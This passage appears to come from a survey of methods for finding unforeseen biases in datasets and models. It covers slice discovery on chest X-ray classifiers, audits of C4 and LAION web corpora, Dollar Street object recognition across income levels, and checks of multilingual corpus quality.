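The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier predicts "healthy" for an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, and the image is equally similar to two slices. The slices have the same size and the same mix of true labels, but the classifier predicts "healthy" for 80% of the first and 40% of the second. If γ is 1, the image is twice as likely to belong to the first slice. If γ is 10, the value the researchers used, it is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. If γ is 0, labels and predictions have no influence and Domino groups images by appearance alone. A high γ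 produces slices with many errors, but the images in them may have little else in common, while a low γ produces coherent slices on which the classifier may do well. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to adjust γ until the slices look right, which is partly a matter of judgement.

Many of the 25 slices contain mostly correct predictions, so Domino ranks the slices by how far the predictions differ from the true labels. If 90% of the images in a slice show a collapsed lung but the classifier predicts one in only 20%, the difference is 0.7 for "collapsed" and 0.7 for "healthy", for a total score of 1.4. A slice with equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms would score zero, because the errors cancel out. To avoid such mixtures, Domino starts each slice with images that nearly all have the same true label and the same prediction.

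In its last step, Domino takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For X-rays, the phrases come from radiologists' reports.

In tests with planted failures, Domino found 36% of the slices (Stanford AI Lab, *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*). Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that users could therefore get a false sense of security when Domino finds nothing.

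### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Chest X-ray classifiers often perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. One team suspected an anatomical cause but ruled out breast shadows. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used slice discovery to look for another explanation.

The method takes its embeddings from the classifier under test, on the grounds that only information available to the classifier can explain its errors. It clusters patients with and without the disease separately, then ranks the clusters by their Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. For a prediction of 90%, (p − y)² is 0.01 if the patient is ill but 0.81 if the patient is healthy, so confident mistakes raise the score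 most. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on the threshold above which a patient is classified as ill.

Small clusters can score badly by chance, so the researchers drew many random samples from each cluster, with replacement, to see how much its score varied. For the worst slice, they chose the cluster whose score was still bad at the favourable end of this range.

For collapsed lung, the best and worst slices differed in how many patients had drains. The classifiers gave higher probabilities to patients with drains, regardless of sex or whether they had a collapsed lung. They did poorly on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on those with a drain but no collapsed lung.

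Drains could also explain the difference between the sexes. In CheXpert, a Stanford collection of X-rays, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A classifier that takes a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung will therefore raise more false alarms for men. Olesen and colleagues trained classifiers on ten random splits of the data and compared the AUC for men and women. The difference was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not when they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1).

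The researchers conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap. This is plausible, since the mechanism is clear and balancing had the expected effect. But the second result does not prove that the gap disappeared, because ten runs may be too few to detect a smaller one. An estimate of the remaining gap, with a margin of error, would be more informative than the p-value. The ten runs also drew on the same collection of patients, so they are not independent. The slices differed in other illnesses too, and the researchers did not test whether these contributed to the gap.

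The drain labels may also be unreliable, as many of them came from non-experts. According to these labels, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women with a collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14 had drains, far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted in their test set. The studies used different samples of patients, but Olesen and colleagues themselves treat the discrepancy as a reason for caution.

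The same method led to a shortcut feature that they had not known about. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, the researchers looked at the best and worst slices and suspected that ECG cables made the difference. They then labelled 100 random images from each slice:

| Share of images with ECG cables | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
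| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The classifier did badly on healthy patients with cables and well on ill patients with cables, as expected if it treats cables as a sign of atelectasis. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, even though the researchers got the idea from the same slices they tested it on. The test needed only 400 labels because the search had already narrowed down where to look. It is less certain that cables explain the gap between men and women in atelectasis, because the researchers did not report a test in which cables were equally common in both groups.

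### Slices that matched no recorded group

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied slice discovery to two medical classifiers without knowing which groups to expect. They removed the true labels from Domino's formula so that a hospital could also use it to sort new patients whose diagnosis is not yet confirmed. They always set the number of slices to 15.

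One classifier detected enlarged hearts in CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with more information about the patients and images. The researchers fitted the slices on 22,263 X-rays and measured accuracy on another 22,281. The classifier was about 90% accurate in most slices but less than 60% accurate in some. No group based on recorded attributes had accuracy that low. The slices did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so an ordinary group audit would not have found them.

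The other classifier detected skin cancer, and its worst slice was even more extreme. The slice contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier's accuracy on it was 5%. At most 17 of the roughly 700 errors could be missed cancers, so nearly all were false alarms. In this dataset the slices did match visible features such as lesion size and colour, but dividing the images by those features did not reveal the same disparities.

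Bissoto and colleagues concluded that slice discovery finds larger disparities than audits based on recorded attributes, and that the two should be used together. The size of the gap between the two methods' results is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems.

### Why the gaps are so large

The researchers defined the gap as the highest accuracy in any slice minus the lowest. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that such measures exaggerate real differences, especially when some groups are small. Suppose a classifier is right 87% of the time for every kind of patient. If one splits 22,281 patients at random into two equal groups, the classifier's accuracy on the two groups will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points. With 15 equal groups, the highest and lowest accuracies will typically differ by about 3 points.

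Chance therefore tends to make the gap among the 15 slices wider than the gap between men and women, but it can't account for a gap of 30 points. The baseline was also easy to beat. For recorded attributes, Bissoto and colleagues gave each image the average accuracy of all the groups it belonged to, and averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. They did not report on combinations of attributes, such as older women with fluid in the lungs, which might have shown wider gaps.

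A bigger problem is that predictions helped to form the slices. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives enough detail to see how much this matters. The classifier's accuracy on the 22,281 test images was 87%. It detected 47% of the enlarged hearts (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94% of the others (its specificity).

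Those three figures imply that about 149 of every 1,000 patients had an enlarged heart. The classifier would correctly flag 70 of them and wrongly flag 51 other patients. Only 58% of its 121 positive predictions would be right, compared with 91% of its negative predictions. Anyone could therefore get one group with an accuracy below 60% and another near 90% just by sorting the images by the classifier's prediction, without finding any hidden group of patients.

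The worst slice in the follow-up closely resembles such a group:

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| Morbidly obese patients | 81% | 47% | 91% |
| Worst slice | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| All positive predictions (calculated) | 58% | 100% | 0% |

Bissoto and colleagues could characterise this slice only by the high scores the classifier gave its members. They say that no recorded factor explains these inflated scores. The slice may contain a real group of patients, but the classifier's low accuracy on it is not evidence that it does.

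They also point out that the slices differ in sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common the disease is. But these measures depend on how you select the images. Any group made up only of positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Even the AUC tends to fall in such a group, because the scores are all high and separate the ill from the healthy less well. The worst slice was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest.

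The follow-up tested the slices on held-out images with a Bonferroni correction, and accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15. This rules out chance as the main explanation, but not the effect of the predictions, which also helped assign the held-out images to slices. A fairer test would compare each slice with random groups of the same size and the same mix of predictions. The 2025 study varied γ and found that the gap grew as predictions gained weight. The researchers chose a γ of 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin lesions, just below the values at which the slices became much less coherent.

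The same problem affects the advice that doctors might draw from a slice. In one slice with unusually many men and patients with a high body mass index, the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a specialist instead of relying on the classifier. But the classifier found 47% among all morbidly obese patients and 48% among all men, about the same as in the whole test set. It might still do worse on obese men as a group, but one would have to measure that on all of them, not only those in the slice.

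Some of the other slices are easier to interpret. The strongest associations were with how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side. The direction of the beam also matters, because the heart looks larger when the beam enters through the chest rather than the back. Another slice had unusually many patients with pacemakers, and the classifier tended to predict an enlarged heart for images in that slice. When the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on this slice, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so an improvement of that size could easily be chance.

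The description of the slices also depends on the embedding, so auditors using different embeddings would suspect different biases. With CLIP, none of the slices was linked to lung diseases. With BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on biomedical images and text, 4 of the 15 were, and one contained mostly older patients, but the link with body mass disappeared. The performance gaps were about the same with both embeddings.

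### Differences that embeddings may hide

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) objects to clustering embeddings at all. A good classifier learns to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as those due to the scanner or the processing software, so its embeddings contain little trace of them. If such a difference does cause errors, the affected images will be scattered across many clusters and the search won't find them.

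Their alternative uses a Fourier transform to break each X-ray down into patterns of different fineness, from broad areas of light and dark to small details and noise. The average strength at each level of fineness gives a curve for each image. They then group images whose curves have a similar shape, regardless of overall brightness or what the images show.

This study compared its clusters with random groups of the same sizes and with the same proportions of ill patients, a control that the comparison by Bissoto and colleagues lacked. The AUC varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. The clusters depend only on the images, so this variation can't result from using the classifier's predictions to form them.

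Halimi and colleagues' most striking result is less convincing. For fluid around the lungs in ChestX-ray14, the worst slice had an AUC of 0.645, while groups based on age, sex and view ranged from 0.824 to 0.863. But that slice appears to be the method's pool of outliers, which has the same AUC and contains every cluster with fewer than ten images. The only thing these images have in common is that they resemble few others. The researchers could not readily explain the drop in performance by anything visible or by the patients' characteristics. A hospital could use such a pool to flag unusual X-rays for a second look, but would not learn what to fix.

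The objection remains largely untested, because the study did not run an embedding-based slice discovery method on the same images. The 2026 follow-up by Bissoto and colleagues suggests that it does not apply to every embedding, since beam direction and view were the clearest patterns in their slices. However, they used an external model, which had never learned to ignore those differences to make a diagnosis. The objection may be stronger against methods that use the classifier's own embeddings, such as that of Olesen and colleagues. Those embeddings should still reveal a drain, which the classifier uses, but they may not reveal a change in image noise that it has learned to ignore.

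Missing information can also be added from other sources. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, ran Domino on embeddings of the radiologist's report and the scanner's data as well as the image. They looked for words that were more common in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified ones. In tests with planted failures, these words often indicated the cause, such as "tube" and "line" when a classifier had learned to rely on medical devices. But when the planted fault was wrong labels, combining all three sources worked less well than using the image alone. Reports also include only what the radiologist thought worth recording.

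Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Metadata* that doctors may not be able to tell from unnamed slices what went wrong or why. Their method predicts attributes such as age, sex and X-ray view from the image, checks those predictions against a small set of patients with known attributes, and compares performance across the resulting groups. Every group therefore has a name from the start. But this is close to an ordinary group audit with estimated labels, and it would reveal the problem with chest drains only if someone had thought to include drains among the attributes.

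## Web text and captioned images too large to read

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers assembled to train language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that it contains about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). A person reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need nearly 1,200 years to finish it. LAION-400M, released in 2021, pairs about 400 million web images with their alt text, the short descriptions that web pages provide for people who can't see the images. Looking at each image for one second would take about 13 years. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages.

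C4 and LAION-400M lack the named columns of the Dutch student records and the diagnoses of the X-rays. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) write in *Datasheet for the Pile* that their own text corpus, the Pile, is too large for anyone to check that every text is what it purports to be.

### The SoUnD checklist

Google researchers proposed a checklist for this problem. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024), in *SoUnD Framework*, sort the possible analyses under three questions:

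- Who is in the data? This covers names, faces, pronouns, dialects and terms for social groups.
- What is in the data? This covers topics, sexual or violent content, and where and when the material was published.
- How are the two associated? For example, which topics occur most often in documents that mention older people?

The checklist also lists what each analysis requires. Counting pronouns takes only a list of pronouns. Counting mentions of social groups takes a list of identity terms, which goes out of date and differs between countries. Topics, sexual imagery and perceived gender each require a classifier, and any bias in the classifier carries over into the result. Some questions have no adequate tool. The 2023 preprint of *SoUnD Framework* lists no comprehensive classifier for dialects and no reliable way to detect hateful symbols in images.

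Díaz and colleagues tried parts of the checklist on both datasets. C4 contained about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They could not count non-binary pronouns because they could not reliably tell a singular "they" from a plural one. Terms for old age occurred only 110,000 times, and the words most associated with "elderly" included "dementia", "alzheimer" and "frail". In LAION-400M, the top three topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic, while those for "transgender" included social issues and discrimination. Filtering out sexual content to reduce this bias would create another, because it could remove nearly half the mentions of some identity terms.

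These results were expected. Díaz and colleagues chose the analyses because earlier studies had reported similar biases, and they call the results toy demonstrations. They don't report how accurate their classifiers were, so the associations are only rough.

The researchers advise against running every combination of analyses. The preprint lists eight analyses of people and ten of content, which makes 80 possible pairings before anyone chooses specific groups. A single pairing of 50 identity terms with 100 topics gives 5,000 comparisons. A significance test would rule out few of these in data this large, and many would be irrelevant to the task. The researchers recommend starting with general questions, such as whether the data depicts people at all, and prioritizing how age, gender and ethnicity relate to sensitive content.

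This keeps the work manageable, but it makes the checklist a group audit. Díaz and colleagues say that the checklist can uncover unanticipated biases, though they expect most users to start with aims already set by company policy, familiar benchmarks or a research question.

### Counting and browsing

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) took a more open approach, using software that counts and searches the contents of a corpus. A corpus contains too many different ten-word phrases to keep in memory, so the software converts each phrase into a short code and counts the codes. Different phrases occasionally get the same code, which makes these counts slightly inexact.

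Some of the sixteen analyses in *What's In My Big Data?* don't require guessing in advance what might be wrong. Document lengths should vary smoothly, so a spike at one length is suspicious. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long; these were mathematics exercises cut off at that point. In C4, similar spikes revealed thousands of near-identical pages, such as those from a phone-lookup site with one page per number. About half the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en were duplicates. The caption "Front Cover" alone appeared a million times in LAION-2B-en.

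These are biases in the measurable sense, because the datasets over-represent whatever the templates and duplicates contain. The makers of Dolma, a later corpus, used such findings to clean their data and fix a bug in their removal of duplicates. But these biases don't concern social groups. To measure toxic language, Elazar and colleagues had to use the standard tools, a classifier and a word list. The classifier marked between 1% and 16.5% of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus, and the word list marked between 0.01% and 16.6%.

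Google's Know Your Data tool lets people browse associations instead. *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* (Díaz and Denton, 2021) applied it to COCO Captions, which has over 300,000 images with five human-written captions each. For any two words, the tool divides the number of captions containing both by the number expected by chance. The expected number is N × P(a) × P(b), where N is the number of captions and P(a) and P(b) are the shares containing each word. "Attractive" occurred with male words 12 times, against about 60 expected, a ratio of 0.2. With female words the ratio was 2.62.

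The researchers had picked words for attractiveness in advance, following earlier work on how visual media portray women. They had also chosen gender as the attribute, but not the activities. To find those, they filtered for caption words containing "-ing" and saw that "shopping" and "cooking" were associated with women, and "skateboarding" and "surfing" with men.

The tool also shows the images behind each number, which can change how a reader interprets it. When Díaz and Denton opened the images that matched both "old" and "running", they found several locomotives and no older people. The two words occurred together less often than expected, and a reader who saw only that number might conclude that the dataset lacks active older people.

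### Asking a language model what differs

Browsing still relies on a person to notice a pattern. A language model can propose one instead, if it receives examples from two sets of texts and has to say how they differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) developed such a method in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. Suppose that an auditor wants to know how the pages that a filter removed differ from those it kept:

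1. Put a few removed pages and a few kept pages into a prompt, and ask the model to complete a sentence about the difference between them.
2. Repeat this with other samples to get a list of candidates, such as "is about medicine" or "contains song lyrics".
3. Have a second model, the verifier, check how often each description is true in larger samples of both sets.
4. Rank the candidates by the result. A description that fits 40% of the removed pages and 5% of the kept ones would rank above one that fits 60% and 50%.

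The researchers tested this procedure on 54 pairs of text sets whose differences people had already described. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 gave a similar description only 7% of the time. Further training and the verifier's ranking raised this to 61%, and a larger version of GPT-3 reached 76%. Today's models would probably do better. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar procedure to images, using a model to caption them first.

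The 76% is the success rate at recovering a difference that people already knew about. An auditor can't infer from it how many of the descriptions proposed for an unfamiliar dataset would be true or important. The auditor also has to choose the two sets to compare, but these needn't be social groups. Comparing what a filter removed with what it kept is a good way to look for unintended biases.

### What the blocklist removed from C4

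Dodge and colleagues made that comparison for C4 in 2021, using older methods. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

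To see what these pages were about, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000, represented each page by the words it used, and sorted the pages into 50 clusters with k-means, without specifying topics in advance. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

They then ran two audits of how the list affected different groups. The first compared 22 kinds of identity mention and found that documents mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. The team read small samples of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The second audit used a classifier to assign each document to a variety of English. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned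 English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The dialect figures are shakier than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to it:

| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 50-60% | 41,930 | 45% |
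| 60-70% | 12,913 | 36% |
| 70-80% | 4,319 | 37% |
| 80-90% | 922 | 31% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23% |

The classifier was wrong more often when its confidence was higher. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had been trained on tweets and evidently associated these names with the dialect. So the 42% is the removal rate for a mixture of African American English and other material. The direction of the bias is probably right, because Deas and colleagues used a different tool to look for grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that the blocklist had made all of them rarer.

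Simply ranking the websites in C4 by amount of text also showed, surprisingly, that Google's patent site was the largest source. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many were probably machine translations. C4 also had 34 million tokens from US military sites.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against blocklists and published C4 with and without blocklist filtering. C4 remained in use, and some later corpora include it, along with any bias the blocklist introduced.

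### LAION-400M and its successors

The first audit of LAION-400M began after users of the dataset's search page reported that harmless queries returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, confirmed this with queries such as "Asian", "aunty" and "big". The search engine might have been at fault, so they also searched the captions directly. Among images whose captions contained "Desi", a term for South Asians, 34% had a sexual term in the caption or web address, compared with 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun".

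The images show that the problem was real, but these percentages are unreliable. The seven sexual terms included "hot" and "adult". If the researchers also counted terms inside longer words, as their description suggests, "hot" would have matched "photo", which is common in web addresses. They gave no comparison figure for neutral words. The dataset's own filter rated 79% of the flagged "Desi" images as unlikely to be explicit. The researchers took this as a sign that the filter was unreliable, but it could equally mean that their word list flagged harmless images.

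Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a larger dataset would be any better. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The larger set had a nearly 12% higher share of captions classified as hateful, a relative increase from roughly 0.6% to 0.7%. Size may not be the cause, because the makers of the larger set had also relaxed the rule for how well a caption must match its image. The classifier's judgments are also debatable. It gave a headline about government spending on "illegal immigrants" a 90% probability of being hateful.

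In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the whole dataset instead of a sample. They detected people in the images and used classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million of these people. Men were 57% more common in images whose captions contained crime-related words than in the dataset overall. People perceived as Black were 51% more common in those images and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more common, while people perceived as White were 22% less common.

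The ethnicity classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree. The scores were 0.64 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Its errors may also not be random, since the gender classifier sometimes used clothes to judge the gender of people who were mostly hidden. If the ethnicity classifier similarly relies on settings such as a battlefield, part of the link between Middle Eastern people and violence comes from the classifier rather than the data.

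The team then ran a more open search. A model wrote a description of each person, and sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding into a few active features, picked out recurring themes. The researchers ranked the themes by how strongly they were associated with each of 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity. Middle Eastern men were associated with weapons and the military, and White women with pregnancy and flowers. Some results were odder, such as a link between Middle Eastern women and data protection. Nobody predicted this link or has explained it, and the study didn't check whether it reflects the images or the method. Links with regional religions and sports are partly a product of the method, because the team searched for country names and related words to collect training images for its ethnicity classifier.

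Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether gender bias in the data predicts gender bias in models. For thousands of words such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching LAION-400M images with the gender bias of models trained on this or similar data. A linear fit explained 60-70% of the variation in model bias between words. This suggests that models pick up much of their gender bias from how often each word appears with women or men in the data, though only retraining a model on altered data would prove it.

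LAION withdrew LAION-5B, its later collection of over five billion captioned images, after a 2023 investigation found that it contained child sexual abuse material. Researchers continued to use LAION-400M, which consists of links to images rather than the images themselves, so it shrinks as web pages disappear. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy downloaded in September 2022, when about 91% of the images were still available.

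### Newer corpora

Recent audits cover more data, but most still start from an attribute chosen in advance. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) detects mentions of protected attributes in Common Crawl text and classifies the tone towards each. Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 open corpora and found it in 0.0009% to 0.18% of documents.

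They also tested 16 automatic filters that developers use to select training text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. But they chose the test documents with the dialect classifier, keeping those it labeled with a probability of at least 80%. Readers had found African American English in fewer than a third of the C4 texts that met this threshold. If the test documents were similar, the filters may often have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms.

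Less predictably, the readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect. A count of texts with those features would have included these posts as representation of the dialect.

The largest audit so far, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), covers 30.9 billion documents in many languages. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents for each of 5,954 combinations of language and region. An algorithm then found the topics in each combination separately, so that small communities' topics would not be lost among those of large ones. This produced 801,344 topics. To compare them with tests of cultural knowledge, the researchers assigned each topic to one of 14 fixed categories. "US Politics" became "Demographics", and "Restaurant Dining" became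 "Concepts". Grouping topics this way would hide an unexpected one that the algorithm had found. The categories also fit the topics poorly. On average, the best category for a topic got a probability of only 12%, compared with the 7% each category would get if all 14 were equally likely. A language model reviewed nearly all the assignments and changed 7% of them.

### Which methods can find the unforeseen

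All these methods require some choice in advance, and they can only surprise an auditor about whatever that choice leaves open.

| Method | Chosen in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| SoUnD analyses | Groups and kinds of content | How strong each association is |
| Counts of lengths and duplicates | What to count | Which documents stand out |
| Know Your Data | Usually one word or group | What it occurs with |
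| Topic clustering | Which documents to cluster | The topics |
| Descriptions by a language model | Two sets to compare | How they differ |
| Themes from sparse autoencoders | The groups | Which themes go with each |

The SoUnD analyses, the classifier-based audits of hate speech and dialect, and the crime-word counts measure biases that researchers already thought to look for. Clustering, length counts and natural-language descriptions can reveal others, but which ones they reveal depends on how they represent the data. For example, Dodge and colleagues used vocabulary to cluster the pages removed from C4, so the clusters mostly reflected topics. A dialect spread thinly across all 50 clusters would not have stood out, which is why they needed a separate classifier, itself flawed, to look for it.

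## Photographs and text from many countries

A single list of groups rarely suits a dataset that covers many countries. For example, caste is an obvious attribute to check in Indian data but is irrelevant in Polish data. Díaz and colleagues expect their SoUnD checklist to take more effort to apply outside Western countries, because most tools work best for English and someone has to decide which groups matter locally. Nobody can read every language in a large web corpus, and labels can mislead because people in different places may use the same word for different objects.

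### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world. Each photograph comes with the object's name, the country and the household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used photographs of 117 kinds of object from homes in 54 countries. They tested five commercial recognition services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and one system trained on public data. Each system gave five guesses per photograph, and people judged whether any guess matched the object's name.

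All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes. On average, accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six systems suggested food for soap in a Nepalese home, while the suggestions for soap in a British home included "sink" and "soap dispenser".

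This was a group audit by income and country. DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes. The usual training collections contain few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers mostly searched for images with English words. When the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, the results were visibly different. The team did not retrain a system to test either explanation, so the audit left the cause open.

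### Why accuracy fell

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for the cause in the photographs themselves. Annotators compared about 14,000 of them with three typical pictures of the same kind of object. They then marked which of 16 visual factors, such as colour, pose or texture, made each photograph different. For each factor, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

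(share of the model's errors with the factor − share of all photographs with it) / share of all photographs with it

Texture was 88% more common among CLIP's errors than among all photographs. In photographs from low-income homes, the factors most associated with errors were texture, occlusion (something blocking the view) and darker lighting. Annotators marked texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes but 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

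However, texture can't explain most of the gap. CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Even if CLIP had misclassified every low-income photograph marked for texture, those photographs would account for only about 10 points of the fall. The "typical" pictures are also a problem, because they were mostly the ones that another model had recognised most confidently. The factors therefore partly measure how much a photograph differs from those that models already recognise easily, so one would expect some association with errors.

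A stronger test is to change the suspected cause and measure the effect. Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photographs marked for texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. There were at most about 390 such photographs, so the gain is 16 photographs or fewer. Texture is probably a real but small cause.

The labels may be another. The annotators disagreed with the label on 18% of the photographs, and the team asked people in several countries to review these cases. Reviewers from the photograph's own region rejected the label 49% of the time, and those from elsewhere 47%. Gustafson and colleagues concluded that regional differences in how people understand the labels matter little. But the same figures imply that roughly 9% of all the labels look wrong even to local people. "Refrigerators" was among the most disputed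 labels. DeVries and colleagues had already noticed that in poorer homes it could refer to pots used for cooling, so a system that answered "pot" would be marked wrong.

Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, tested the effect of the labels directly. They used language models to name the object in each photograph and compare that name with the original label. On average, 38% of the photographs under a label did not match it. One photograph labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal that a household in Malawi uses to clean teeth. They then had CLIP search for photographs by function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", instead of by label.

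Searching by function narrowed the gap in recall (the share of the right photographs that the model found) between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. Each comparison used the same model and photographs, so the change must have come from the words. But overall recall fell, so the gap may have narrowed partly because results for richer homes got worse. Combining the label with the function worked better, improving recall markedly for poorer homes and lowering it slightly for richer ones.

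### Results for newer models

Newer models still do worse on poorer homes. *DINOv3* (2025) gives Dollar Street scores for three models that learn from images without text:

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 |

The performance gap between high and low incomes shrank from 27 to 21 points, partly because models had little room to improve at high incomes. *STAMP* (2026) found the opposite trend on a smaller set of 1,600 Dollar Street images, where better models gained more on higher-income homes. That set covers only incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month, so it leaves out the poorest households.

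More training data has only slightly improved how well models trained on both images and text name Dollar Street objects. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computing for each. The error rates in naming the objects were 50.0%, 48.6% and 47.4% respectively. The error rate in identifying where a photograph came from fell much more, from 64.6% to 53.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that a common way of cleaning such data, keeping only images that CLIP rates as matching their captions well, can reduce its cultural diversity.

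The pattern by income can even reverse when the task is to guess a photograph's location. *Crossroads of Continents* (2024) tested whether GPT-4V, a chat model that accepts images, could identify the region a photograph came from. The model was more accurate for poorer homes in Africa and Asia, and for richer homes in the Americas. It may associate Africa with poverty and America with wealth. An auditor who looked only at accuracy in Africa might conclude that the model worked well for poor households, when a stereotype was helping it guess. None of these studies tested the latest chat models.

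### A hundred lines from each language

An auditor may not know whether a text corpus is in the right language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair, from five public datasets. They recruited 51 volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. For each corpus, a volunteer read a random sample of up to 100 lines and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. Volunteers could also mark translated text as wrongly translated. Those who didn't know a language used dictionaries and internet searches. Checking a sample took between two minutes and two hours.

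In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half the lines were usable, and 15 had no correct lines. Much of the "Hawaiian" text in mC4, a dataset that Google used to train a language model, was in Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, JW300, 48 corpora were labeled with sign language codes but contained written text, mostly in English or Spanish. The volunteers looked for fixed categories of error, but they could find the Twi text without suspecting it in advance.

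Earlier checks had missed these problems because they mostly covered large languages. The makers of CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, had tested the quality of its sentences on six European languages. Averages over a whole dataset also favour large languages, as these shares of correct lines show:

| Dataset | Each language counts equally | Each sentence counts equally |
|---|---|---|
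| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |

English alone makes up 43% of the sentences in OSCAR, so a random sample from the whole dataset would look nearly perfect.

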